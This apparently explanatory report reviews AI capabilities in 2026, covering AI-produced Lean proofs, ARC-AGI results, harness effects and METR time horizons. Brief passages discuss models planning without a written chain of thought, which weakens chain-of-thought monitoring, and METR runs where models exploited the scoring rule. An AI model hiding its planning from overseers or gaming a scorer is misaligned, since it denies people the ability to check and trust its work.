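Here *ν* is the fluid's viscosity and *f* is an outside force, such as stirring. Engineers use the equations every day, but nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could "blow up", meaning that a small part of the fluid would move infinitely fast and the solution would break down. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The official description lists four statements, and proving any one of them would solve the problem. Statements A and B say that the flow always stays smooth without an outside force, either in unlimited space or in a repeating box. Statements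 C and D say that the flow fails to stay smooth for some smooth starting flow and smooth force.

OpenAI made the claim in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September with a written proof and a version in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. The proof starts from a fluid at rest and establishes C and D, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. The Next Web reports that, by OpenAI's account, about 10,000 agents working at once took 88 hours and cost millions of dollars. If all of them ran the whole time, that is about 100 years of work for a single agent. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours on the Lean version.

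The outside force makes the result narrower than the headlines suggested. According to Scientific American, most experts leave the force, *f*, out of the problem because they assume it doesn't affect whether the flow blows up. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa saw that the force alone might be enough to make a solution blow up. By 15 August 2026, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used their method, with help from AI models, to prove blow-up for the Euler equations, the version without viscosity. OpenAI's agents also relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work, according to Quanta Magazine. OpenAI has a good claim to have answered the question as the Clay Institute wrote it, but a proof of C and D does not settle whether a fluid can blow up without an outside force.

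Mathematicians who spoke to NPR believe the 166-page proof is correct but have learned little from it. James Maynard of Oxford said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it was very hard to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought it could help the field after serious rewriting. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. Understanding AI reports that Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution of their own on 20 November.

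### What a Lean proof establishes

Long proofs were hard to check even before AI. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that the way greengrocers stack oranges is the tightest possible. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*, twelve referees worked on it for four years and said they were 99% sure it was correct. Hales then set out to have a computer check it, which took until 2014.

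Lean divides that kind of checking between two programs. The elaborator is large and expands what the author wrote into a long chain of elementary logical steps. The kernel is small and checks that each step follows from the rules, whether a person or a model wrote the proof. The kernel will reject a bad chain, so a bug in the elaborator usually does no harm, and users mainly have to trust the kernel. Programmers have also rewritten the kernel in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one version is unlikely to turn up in another.

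If the kernel accepts a file, the theorem in it follows from the axioms. People still have to check that it is the right theorem. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* lists several ways to go wrong. A user can prove some other statement and name it `TheRiemannHypothesis`, or change Lean's definition of the ordinary numbers so that a theorem looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but means something else. A user can also skip a step with the command `sorry` or add a false axiom, but these tricks are easy to catch because Lean can list every axiom a proof uses, and a legitimate proof needs at most three standard ones.

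Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, contains formal statements of some famous problems, and its maintainers have already checked those statements. For anything else, a Lean expert has to check that the formal statement matches the mathematical claim. That will be harder for a claim about fluids than for one about whole numbers, because the statement has to define smooth flows, forces and solutions correctly.

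### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function. For numbers *s* greater than 1 it is the sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \dots$$

and mathematicians have a standard way to extend it to complex numbers. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. If so, the prime numbers stay close to a known formula, and for *x* above about 2,700 the number of primes up to *x* differs from it by less than √*x* · ln *x* / 8π. There are 78,498 primes below one million and the formula gives about 78,628. The error is 130, well within the limit of 550.

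On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced in a four-page note on his website that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he published no version for human readers because the machine-written draft was more than 250,000 pages long.

Volunteers began checking the proof at once, and the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported file. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's library was identical to the statement already in Mathlib. Several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the exported file, which contains no code that could run and interfere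 with the check. For two of these checkers there is also a formal guarantee that every false proof will fail, as long as set theory itself is sound, which reduces the worry that Lean's logic has a flaw.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log of checks confirming that all 175,187 modules in the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis compiled and that the five main theorems use only the three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Some further checks were still running on 22 November, but the finished ones had found no errors, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a report on the Russian site ixbt.com. The verified theorems also cover a generalised form of the hypothesis, though only for Dirichlet L-functions.

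This is the best-confirmed of the AI-produced proofs of 2026. Human readers had to judge only a one-line statement, which other people had written before the proof existed. Several independently written programs checked the rest, so an error would have to get past all of them. The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

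It is less clear how much of the work was Claude's. Alpöge chose the starting point, a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's proof relies on a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says that he found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be and "far outpaced me near the finish line". In a footnote he admits that he is not yet expert in Claude's parts and that his summary of them might make no sense. One specialist told Quanta Magazine that the Lean code was the only reason to take the note seriously. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof that its author did not fully understand, according to a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*

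On the same day, Conrad's former doctoral student Alessandro Masullo released an incomplete 900-page proof. He had worked on it for almost 12 years, without AI and with a completely different approach. Conrad finds the proof credible, and mathematicians are still reading it.

Zvi Mowshowitz credits the proof to Claude and Alpöge in his Thanksgiving newsletter, and reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. At 40 lines a page, that is about 1,900 pages, which a determined group of specialists could read. Terence Tao of UCLA said in March that mathematicians prize such problems partly because a solution should require a new type of mathematics or an unexpected connection. Nobody can yet tell whether this proof contains either, which gives specialists good reason to read it.

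The speed surprised people who follow the field closely. According to Understanding AI, Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Forecasters with strong track records had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

### Hundreds of results at once

On 6 October, between the two Millennium announcements, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from the unpublished model behind its Navier–Stokes proof. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results among them. Many come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. In late November, Engadget still expected confirmation to take some time (*Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*).

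If an expert needed only one day to check each manuscript, the whole set would take about three working years. Readers also have no obvious person to ask, because "OpenAI" is the only author listed. David Holmes, a mathematician at Leiden, told Quanta Magazine that an author normally takes responsibility for a text and can answer questions about it, and that a language model can't fill all of an author's roles. Until outsiders have checked the manuscripts, their number is a poor measure of how many problems the model solved.

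### Why checkable subjects moved fastest

Reinforcement learning works better in subjects where a machine can check the answers, and automatic checking also helps when a model is working on a hard problem. Suppose 10,000 agents each write a proof and ten of the proofs are correct. A careful human reader who wrongly accepts only 1% of the false proofs would approve about 100 of them along with the ten correct ones, while a proof checker would approve only the ten correct ones.

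Checking also lets agents build on each other's work. For an earlier, 13-million-line Lean proof, Claude worked with "cards", each holding the statement of one theorem and, once the system had accepted it, the proof. The finished work had 29,511 theorems, according to Anthropic. One early mistake could invalidate the rest of an ordinary argument of that length, but here agents can build on each theorem because the software has already checked its proof.

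Success of this kind may not carry over to other work. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Even within research, there is no correct answer to check against when deciding which question is worth asking, and models do much worse at open-ended projects.

Laboratory experiments can test ideas, but their results arrive slowly. Xataka reports that one independent checker went through the whole Riemann proof in 28 minutes, whereas a biologist testing an idea about an enzyme may have to order DNA, grow cells, purify a protein and measure what it does, which takes days or weeks per attempt. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers use models to suggest ideas, design experiments and troubleshoot laboratory methods. However, it is hard to say how much a model contributed to any particular discovery.

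A dispute from September 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell what a model contributed to a discovery. Anthropic said Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. A research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, according to the New York Times. If the group is right, the model started with a good part of the answer. Bloom could settle the matter of the ten Erdős problems by pointing to published papers, but settling this dispute would require comparing what the group gave Claude with what Claude added.

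## Can they solve unfamiliar problems and learn from experience?

OpenAI's agents relied heavily on earlier work by two mathematicians when they worked on the Navier–Stokes problem. The agents' success therefore fits an old suspicion that language models recombine their training data and fail when a problem resembles nothing in it.

The suspicion that models only retrieve text is hard to defend now that one of them has disproved Erdős's conjecture about dots on a sheet of paper. The ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests of general intelligence, makes a more careful claim in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It accepts that reasoning models can adapt to some new tasks. But it argues that they can take over the work in a field only if the base model contains a lot of knowledge about it and a machine can check the answers, whereas people can reason about things they know little about. If so, models should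 do badly at puzzles that need almost no knowledge but follow rules nobody has seen before.

### Puzzles that need no knowledge

The researcher François Chollet published the first set of such puzzles, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. According to ARC Prize, he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it had. By that definition, a high score on a test the system has practised for is little evidence of intelligence.

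Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, a "before" and an "after", and the solver has to work out the rule that links them and apply it to a test grid. The rule changes from one puzzle to the next. In the first pair of an invented example, a blue square starts near the top of the grid and ends on the bottom row. In the second pair, a red square stops one row higher because there is a grey block underneath it. The test grid has a red square above a blue one, with a grey block at the bottom of the same column. Most people will see that coloured squares fall until something stops them, and will draw the blue square on the grey block and the red square on the blue one.

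ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the format but combines several rules in one puzzle. In a harder version of the invented example, the colour of the border might decide whether squares fall downwards or to the left. People need about 300 seconds for an average puzzle, compared with about 30 seconds in the first set. At launch, ARC Prize (2025) reported that each puzzle had been solved by at least two people within two attempts, while language models without reasoning scored 0%.

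For years, making models bigger barely raised scores on ARC-AGI-1. The winning entry in a 2020 competition solved 20% of it, and by early 2024 the best score was about 34%, although base models had grown more than 10,000-fold, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). Scores rose quickly once models could reason while answering. On the ARC-AGI-2 test, OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025 and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2% that December. GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

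Some of that rise may come from training on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent millions of them, keep the solutions that a program confirms, and train on those. The foundation believes that something like this happened, by accident or on purpose. As evidence it cites Gemini 3 Deep Think, which wrote in its chain of thought that 3 stood for green and 6 for magenta, as they do in ARC-AGI, although the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention the test.

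The IT company Cognizant trained a small model, with 75 million parameters, only on ARC puzzles. The company reports in *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) that the model solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, so a high score on that set doesn't require general ability. The model scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2.

### Answers without written reasoning

The best models now need less written reasoning to solve these puzzles. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a September 2026 test in which GPT-6 Astra had to start its reply with the final answer, without writing a chain of thought. It solved 92% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 55% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. GPT-5.5, released that spring, solved 28% and 1%. Nine months before the test, GPT-5.2 Pro needed a chain of thought to score about as well as Astra did on ARC-AGI-2, although on a different selection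 of puzzles.

Extra tokens give a model more computation, which helps even if the text is meaningless. When the testers added a list of the numbers from 1 to 500 to competition mathematics questions, Astra's accuracy rose from 77% to almost 90%.

The testers also estimated that Astra, working this way, succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person about 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. That estimate is shaky, partly because Astra got nearly everything right on ten of the 37 benchmarks. A curve fitted to the short-answer tests alone gave 2.5 hours. The testers then added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, assumed that Astra would fail all of them, and got 19 minutes. On the benchmarks that still gave a usable estimate, the median was only two or three minutes. Astra was also still weak at some short puzzles, solving 31% of the sudokus and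 15% of the KenKen grids.

The gain in accuracy is much clearer than the estimate in minutes, and it matters for safety. Developers read chains of thought to check whether a model is planning something it shouldn't, and they can see less of that planning if the model can do it without writing. One commenter on the results feared that Astra was already impossible to monitor in the ways that matter. Another replied that an hour or less of hidden thinking was too little for real long-term planning, if the companies were competent.

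### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

A year earlier, the debate was about models that wrote at length and still failed. *The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025 by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose difficulty could be raised step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, the player swaps two rows of pieces, and in Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. In River Crossing, pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom.

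On easy versions of the puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on versions of medium difficulty, and beyond some point both kinds solved none. As the puzzles approached that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although they were well below their output limit. On the Tower of Hanoi, they failed at about the same puzzle size even when the prompt included the correct procedure.

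The number of moves in that puzzle grows very fast. To move *n* discs, the player has to move the top *n* − 1 out of the way, move the largest disc, and then move the others back on top of it. The minimum number of moves is therefore

$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1 = 2^n - 1$$

which gives 1,023 moves for 10 discs and 32,767 for 15. The Apple team required every move in writing, and a single illegal one counted as failure. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would finish 7 discs (127 moves) in 88% of attempts and 10 discs in 36%. It would practically never finish 15. A sharp collapse in the score can therefore come from a small, constant error rate.

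Alex Lawsen, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed the model Claude Opus as a co-author. Lawsen argued that the models had run out of room to write, and that some had written that they were cutting the list short. He also pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, so the Apple team had marked models as wrong for failing to solve impossible puzzles. When he asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 discs, several models wrote a correct one. He later said he had meant the reply partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes.

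The objection about River Crossing is right. The objection about length explains only the failures on the largest towers. If a move takes ten tokens, 15 discs need about 328,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 that the Apple team allowed. But the models were already failing at around 10 discs, which need only about 10,000 tokens. The correct program is also weak evidence, because it appears in many textbooks.

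Later work also traced some failures to the models and others to the tests. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues let models solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages, so length was no longer a problem, but the models still struggled at around eight discs. On River Crossing puzzles that had a solution, the models could handle more than 100 pairs. In November 2025, Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant had a small OpenAI model solve 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. They asked for one move at a time and chose each move by a vote among several answers. The researchers supplied the plan, so the model only had to follow it, but their result shows that long tasks can fail because of small errors that a better harness can catch.

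### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. In one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, the player has to experiment to find out what the guards do and what counts as winning. Later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones.

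The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the model takes *a*, the level earns

$$S = \left(\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)\right)^2$$

and later levels count for more. A model that finishes everything but takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. The testers stop a model at five times the human number, where a level would earn only 4%. A score near zero can therefore hide some progress. At the launch, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

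The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games depends on how it chose them. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two finished every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones. OpenAI had an interest in that comparison, but the two-in-ten rule does set a standard well above what an average person can do.

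### One model with two scores

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the private games with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The scores differed mostly because of what each harness let the model remember.

With the Standard harness, the model gets back only the notes it wrote, and its private reasoning is discarded after every move. OpenAI had complained about this in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The model had to work out the game afresh each turn, and once the history passed 175,000 characters, or about 42 screens at one character per cell, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. The second harness, the Provider Adapter, keeps the private reasoning from one move to the next and uses compaction, summarising a long history instead of cutting off the beginning.

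Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and its reasoning setting at "none", compared with 62.7% in the Standard harness at the maximum setting. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper, presumably because the model no longer had to repeat its own thinking. Its 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

The 62.7% score is the one to use for comparing models from different companies, because they all get the same interface. It also measures how well a model can keep its own notes. The 99.9% score is closer to what a customer would see, since OpenAI uses the same two features in its products. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though the two scores come from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, the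 score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra.

Even so, the harness can't explain the whole result. When OpenAI gave Sol the same two features, its score on the easier public games rose from 13.3% to only 38.3%. The Provider Adapter also contained no hints about the games. Hints can produce high scores that don't carry over to other games. The foundation found this with a harness that researchers at Duke built around three public games, which raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

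ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. By November, other companies had similar totals.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
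| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |

The last column is comparable with Astra's 62.7% only if the harness was the same. The lower half of the table is more informative, because these models solve most of the static puzzles but almost none of the games. The gap could be due to practice on similar puzzles or to a weaker ability to learn over many moves.

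The prediction that AI models would fail at unfamiliar tasks has turned out wrong for the strongest models on the test that the ARC Prize Foundation built to check it. Since March, developers may have trained their models on similar games they made themselves, which could explain a near-perfect score. The foundation deliberately made its private games different from the public ones, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out. ARC Prize does not call Astra a general intelligence, and notes that the games have fixed rules and a definite end, unlike most situations outside a test.

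### What remains after the task

Astra learned the rules of each game by playing it, but its parameters did not change. Everything it learned was in its context window, the text that a model can take in at once, and was lost when the harness cleared the window.

A programmer who has the model fix the shop's discount bug meets the same limit. During the session, the model detects that the receipt code repeats the pricing mistake. That information is missing from a new session the next day unless someone saved a note and the harness loads it. Notes work well for such facts but less well for skills that are hard to put into words, and each note takes up space in the context window. A job that produces 50,000 tokens of documents and messages a day would fill a million-token window in 20 working days, and then a person or program has to decide what to leave out.

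The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's June 2025 essay *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner* focuses on models' failure to learn from experience. He had spent more than 100 hours building small tools with language models for his own work, such as rewriting transcripts, and found that the models never improved at it the way an employee would. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting each pupil try once, then giving written advice to the next. Nobody would learn to play that way, however good the advice. Patel gave even odds that AI would be able to learn an office job as easily as a person by 2032.

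Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave a similar diagnosis on Patel's podcast that October. He described a model's parameters as a hazy recollection of its training data and the context window as its working memory. They discussed figures for Meta's Llama 3, which has 70 billion parameters of 16 bits each and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. That is about 0.07 bits of parameters per training token. In the context window, the model stores about 320 kilobytes per token, roughly 35 million times as much. Karpathy thought that models lack anything like sleep, during which people seem to turn the day's experience into lasting memory.

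One possible remedy is to change a model's parameters after release, but training on new material tends to damage what the model learned before. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at MIT had a model read a short passage, write its own study notes and train on them. It then answered 47% of questions about the passage correctly without seeing it again, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage itself. But as it trained on one passage after another, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

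In September 2025, Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, reported that it was retraining its autocomplete model several times a day based on which suggestions users accepted. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. The model does retain what it learns from experience, but this method needs an enormous number of users and produces one model for all of them, so it would not teach a model the habits of a single office.

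Most other attempts improve the model's notes instead of changing its parameters. When Astra could run code during the ARC-AGI-3 games, it wrote a route finder for the maze, then separate programs for combat and for predicting the patrols. A model could reuse such programs in a later session.

Artificial Analysis ran a similar test in November 2026 with a simulated humanoid robot. Each model had five practice runs per task, could save instructions for itself, and then faced rooms it hadn't seen. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of its 100 attempts, but that no model got any laundry into the washing machine. The models mainly struggled to grasp objects, and five practice runs and a page of advice did not fix this. Measuring how much the saved instructions helped would require a comparison with models that had no practice.

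### A score for general intelligence

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten areas, including memory, from a leading psychological theory of human abilities and makes each worth ten points.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
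| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

In "A Definition of AGI", GPT-5 scored 13 points higher than GPT-4 in mathematics and reasoning combined, but no higher in storage, the ability to learn something new and remember it in a later session. The paper describes very long context windows as a way to cover up that gap.

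The total depends heavily on the weights, and the psychological theory gives no reason to weight the ten areas equally. If storage counted for 30% and the other nine areas shared the rest equally, GPT-5's score would drop from 57% to 44%. Adding the scores also implies that strength in one area makes up for a zero in another. The paper warns against relying on the total, because a system with full marks in nine areas and no lasting memory would score 90% despite having a kind of amnesia.

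It is also debatable whether a model with good notes should still score zero. An employer mainly wants the information to be available next week and may not care whether it is stored in the model's parameters or in a file. A file is probably enough for facts about a customer, and easier to correct. Patel's saxophone pupil is the harder case. Better scores on ARC-AGI-3 don't show whether models can handle it, because every game in that test ends before the model would need long-term memory of it.

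## How long a task can they finish on their own?

Every game in ARC-AGI-3 fits into one session, as do most of the questions and puzzles used to test models. An employer deciding what to hand over to an agent also needs to know how big a job it can finish before something goes wrong. The best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. The evaluation group METR introduced the measure in March 2025, and METR's chart shows the horizon doubling every few months. The AI Futures Project, a group known for forecasts of very fast progress, has called the time horizon the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Nathan Witkin quotes that judgement in *Against the METR graph* and rejects it. He thinks the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon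 replace workers or endanger people.

### From timed tasks to a curve

METR uses a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take a person anywhere from a few seconds to more than eight hours. Each task is self-contained, and a program can score the result. METR hires professionals with about five years of experience on average, gives them the same instructions and tools as the models, and asks them to work as fast as they can, according to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It then defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If three people need 1, 2 and 4 hours, the length is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or 2 hours. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester took while checking the task.

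Next, METR connects the model to a harness and has it attempt each task six times, which makes about 1,000 runs in all. Reviewers look for runs in which the model got its score by exploiting the scoring rule, and correct the results. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures. If *t* is the length of a task and *h* is the 50% horizon, the probability of success is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

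where *β* is the steepness of the curve. This is the same S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses for its index, with the logarithm of task length as the measure of difficulty. Each doubling of the length therefore reduces the odds of success by the same factor.

Claude Opus 4.5 is a good example. In December 2025, METR estimated its 50% horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so

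$$\left(\frac{27}{289}\right)^{\beta} = \frac{1}{4}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln(289/27)} \approx 0.58$$

With this steepness, the odds of success fall by a third each time the task doubles in length. A model with a "five-hour horizon" would finish about 33% of 16-hour tasks (two working days), since (960/289)^0.58 is about 2.0, and would fail about a fifth of half-hour tasks.

The hours in these figures are how long the tasks take people. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each do one. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

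A 50% success rate is also an average, and a model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes on the original suite. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again therefore helps less than one might expect. If each attempt at a mixed task has an independent 50% chance of success, five attempts raise the overall chance of at least one success from 50% to about 66%. If that were true of every task, five attempts would raise it to 97%.

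### A constant rate of failure

Toby Ord has proposed a simpler model, in which an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. Success then halves with each additional horizon's worth of work, in the way that a radioactive material decays:

$$p(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

The model needs only one number for each agent. Given Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of 289 minutes, it predicts an 80% horizon of 289 × log₂(1/0.8), or about 93 minutes. This is more than three times the 27 minutes that METR found.

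| Length of task | METR's logistic curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 93 minutes | 66% | 80% |
| 289 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% | 10% |

The prediction for GPT-5, 44 minutes, is closer to the measured value, which was 25 minutes according to the forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Both models did worse on short tasks than a constant failure rate would imply. GPT-5's split into thirds suggests this is because Ord's model treats all tasks of a given length as equally hard, while in METR's suite a model fails some short tasks every time and never fails some long ones. Mixing easy and hard tasks flattens the curve.

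The choice between the logistic curve and Ord's matters most far from the 50% point. On a task ten times as long as its horizon, Opus 4.5 would succeed about once in five attempts by the logistic curve and once in a thousand by Ord's. An employer who wants 99% reliability could hand over tasks of about four minutes by Ord's curve, but only seven seconds by the logistic one. Nobody has good data at that level of reliability, and METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

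### The results so far

In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and remeasured 14 models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the old and new values. The table shows 50% horizons with their confidence intervals, plus the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

| Model | Released | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
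|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min (28 to 94) | 60 min (32 to 106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 min (48 to 165) | 121 min (74 to 201) |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 min (44 to 144) | 101 min (58 to 170) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 min (68 to 281) | 214 min (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 min (110 to 1,268) | 320 min (170 to 729) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | 12 hours (5 to 66) |

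METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The January figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are therefore probably a little high.

The rise over 2025 is much larger than the uncertainty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's interval ends at 106 minutes, and Opus 4.5's begins at 170. Comparisons between neighbouring models are much less reliable. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% when METR changed its task suite, which is more than the difference between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 on the new suite.

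The intervals widen at the top because, as with Epoch AI's index, the suite has few tasks that the best models fail. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a March 2026 post by a METR staff member, reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of a set of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four reliably. Opus 4.6's measured time horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but Lee points out that nobody can tell whether this was real acceleration or a statistical accident. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, at 16 hours or more, it also warned on the chart that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

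People quote very different growth rates from this series, depending on where they start and which suite they use.

| Starting year | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year at the newer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR did not retest the oldest models, so the 2019 figure in the newer column is partly based on the original values. Growth from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 would reach about 43 hours a year later at the slowest rate and about 200 hours at the fastest.

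The recent trend is probably steeper than the long one. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that two separate lines fit the logarithm of the METR horizon better than one, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as the others. The 89-day figure is less certain because it covers only two years and moved by 20 days when METR changed the tasks. A LessWrong post, *METR time horizons*, puts current growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 110 days. Its author expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable share of computing spending and developers can no longer increase spending on it so quickly.

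METR prefers an exponential trend to a straight line because the exponential fits the data up to March 2025 much better. It has also considered an S-shaped trend, which levels off, but found no sign of slowing. Without such a sign, small changes in the data would move the predicted ceiling enormously.

### One model with three horizons

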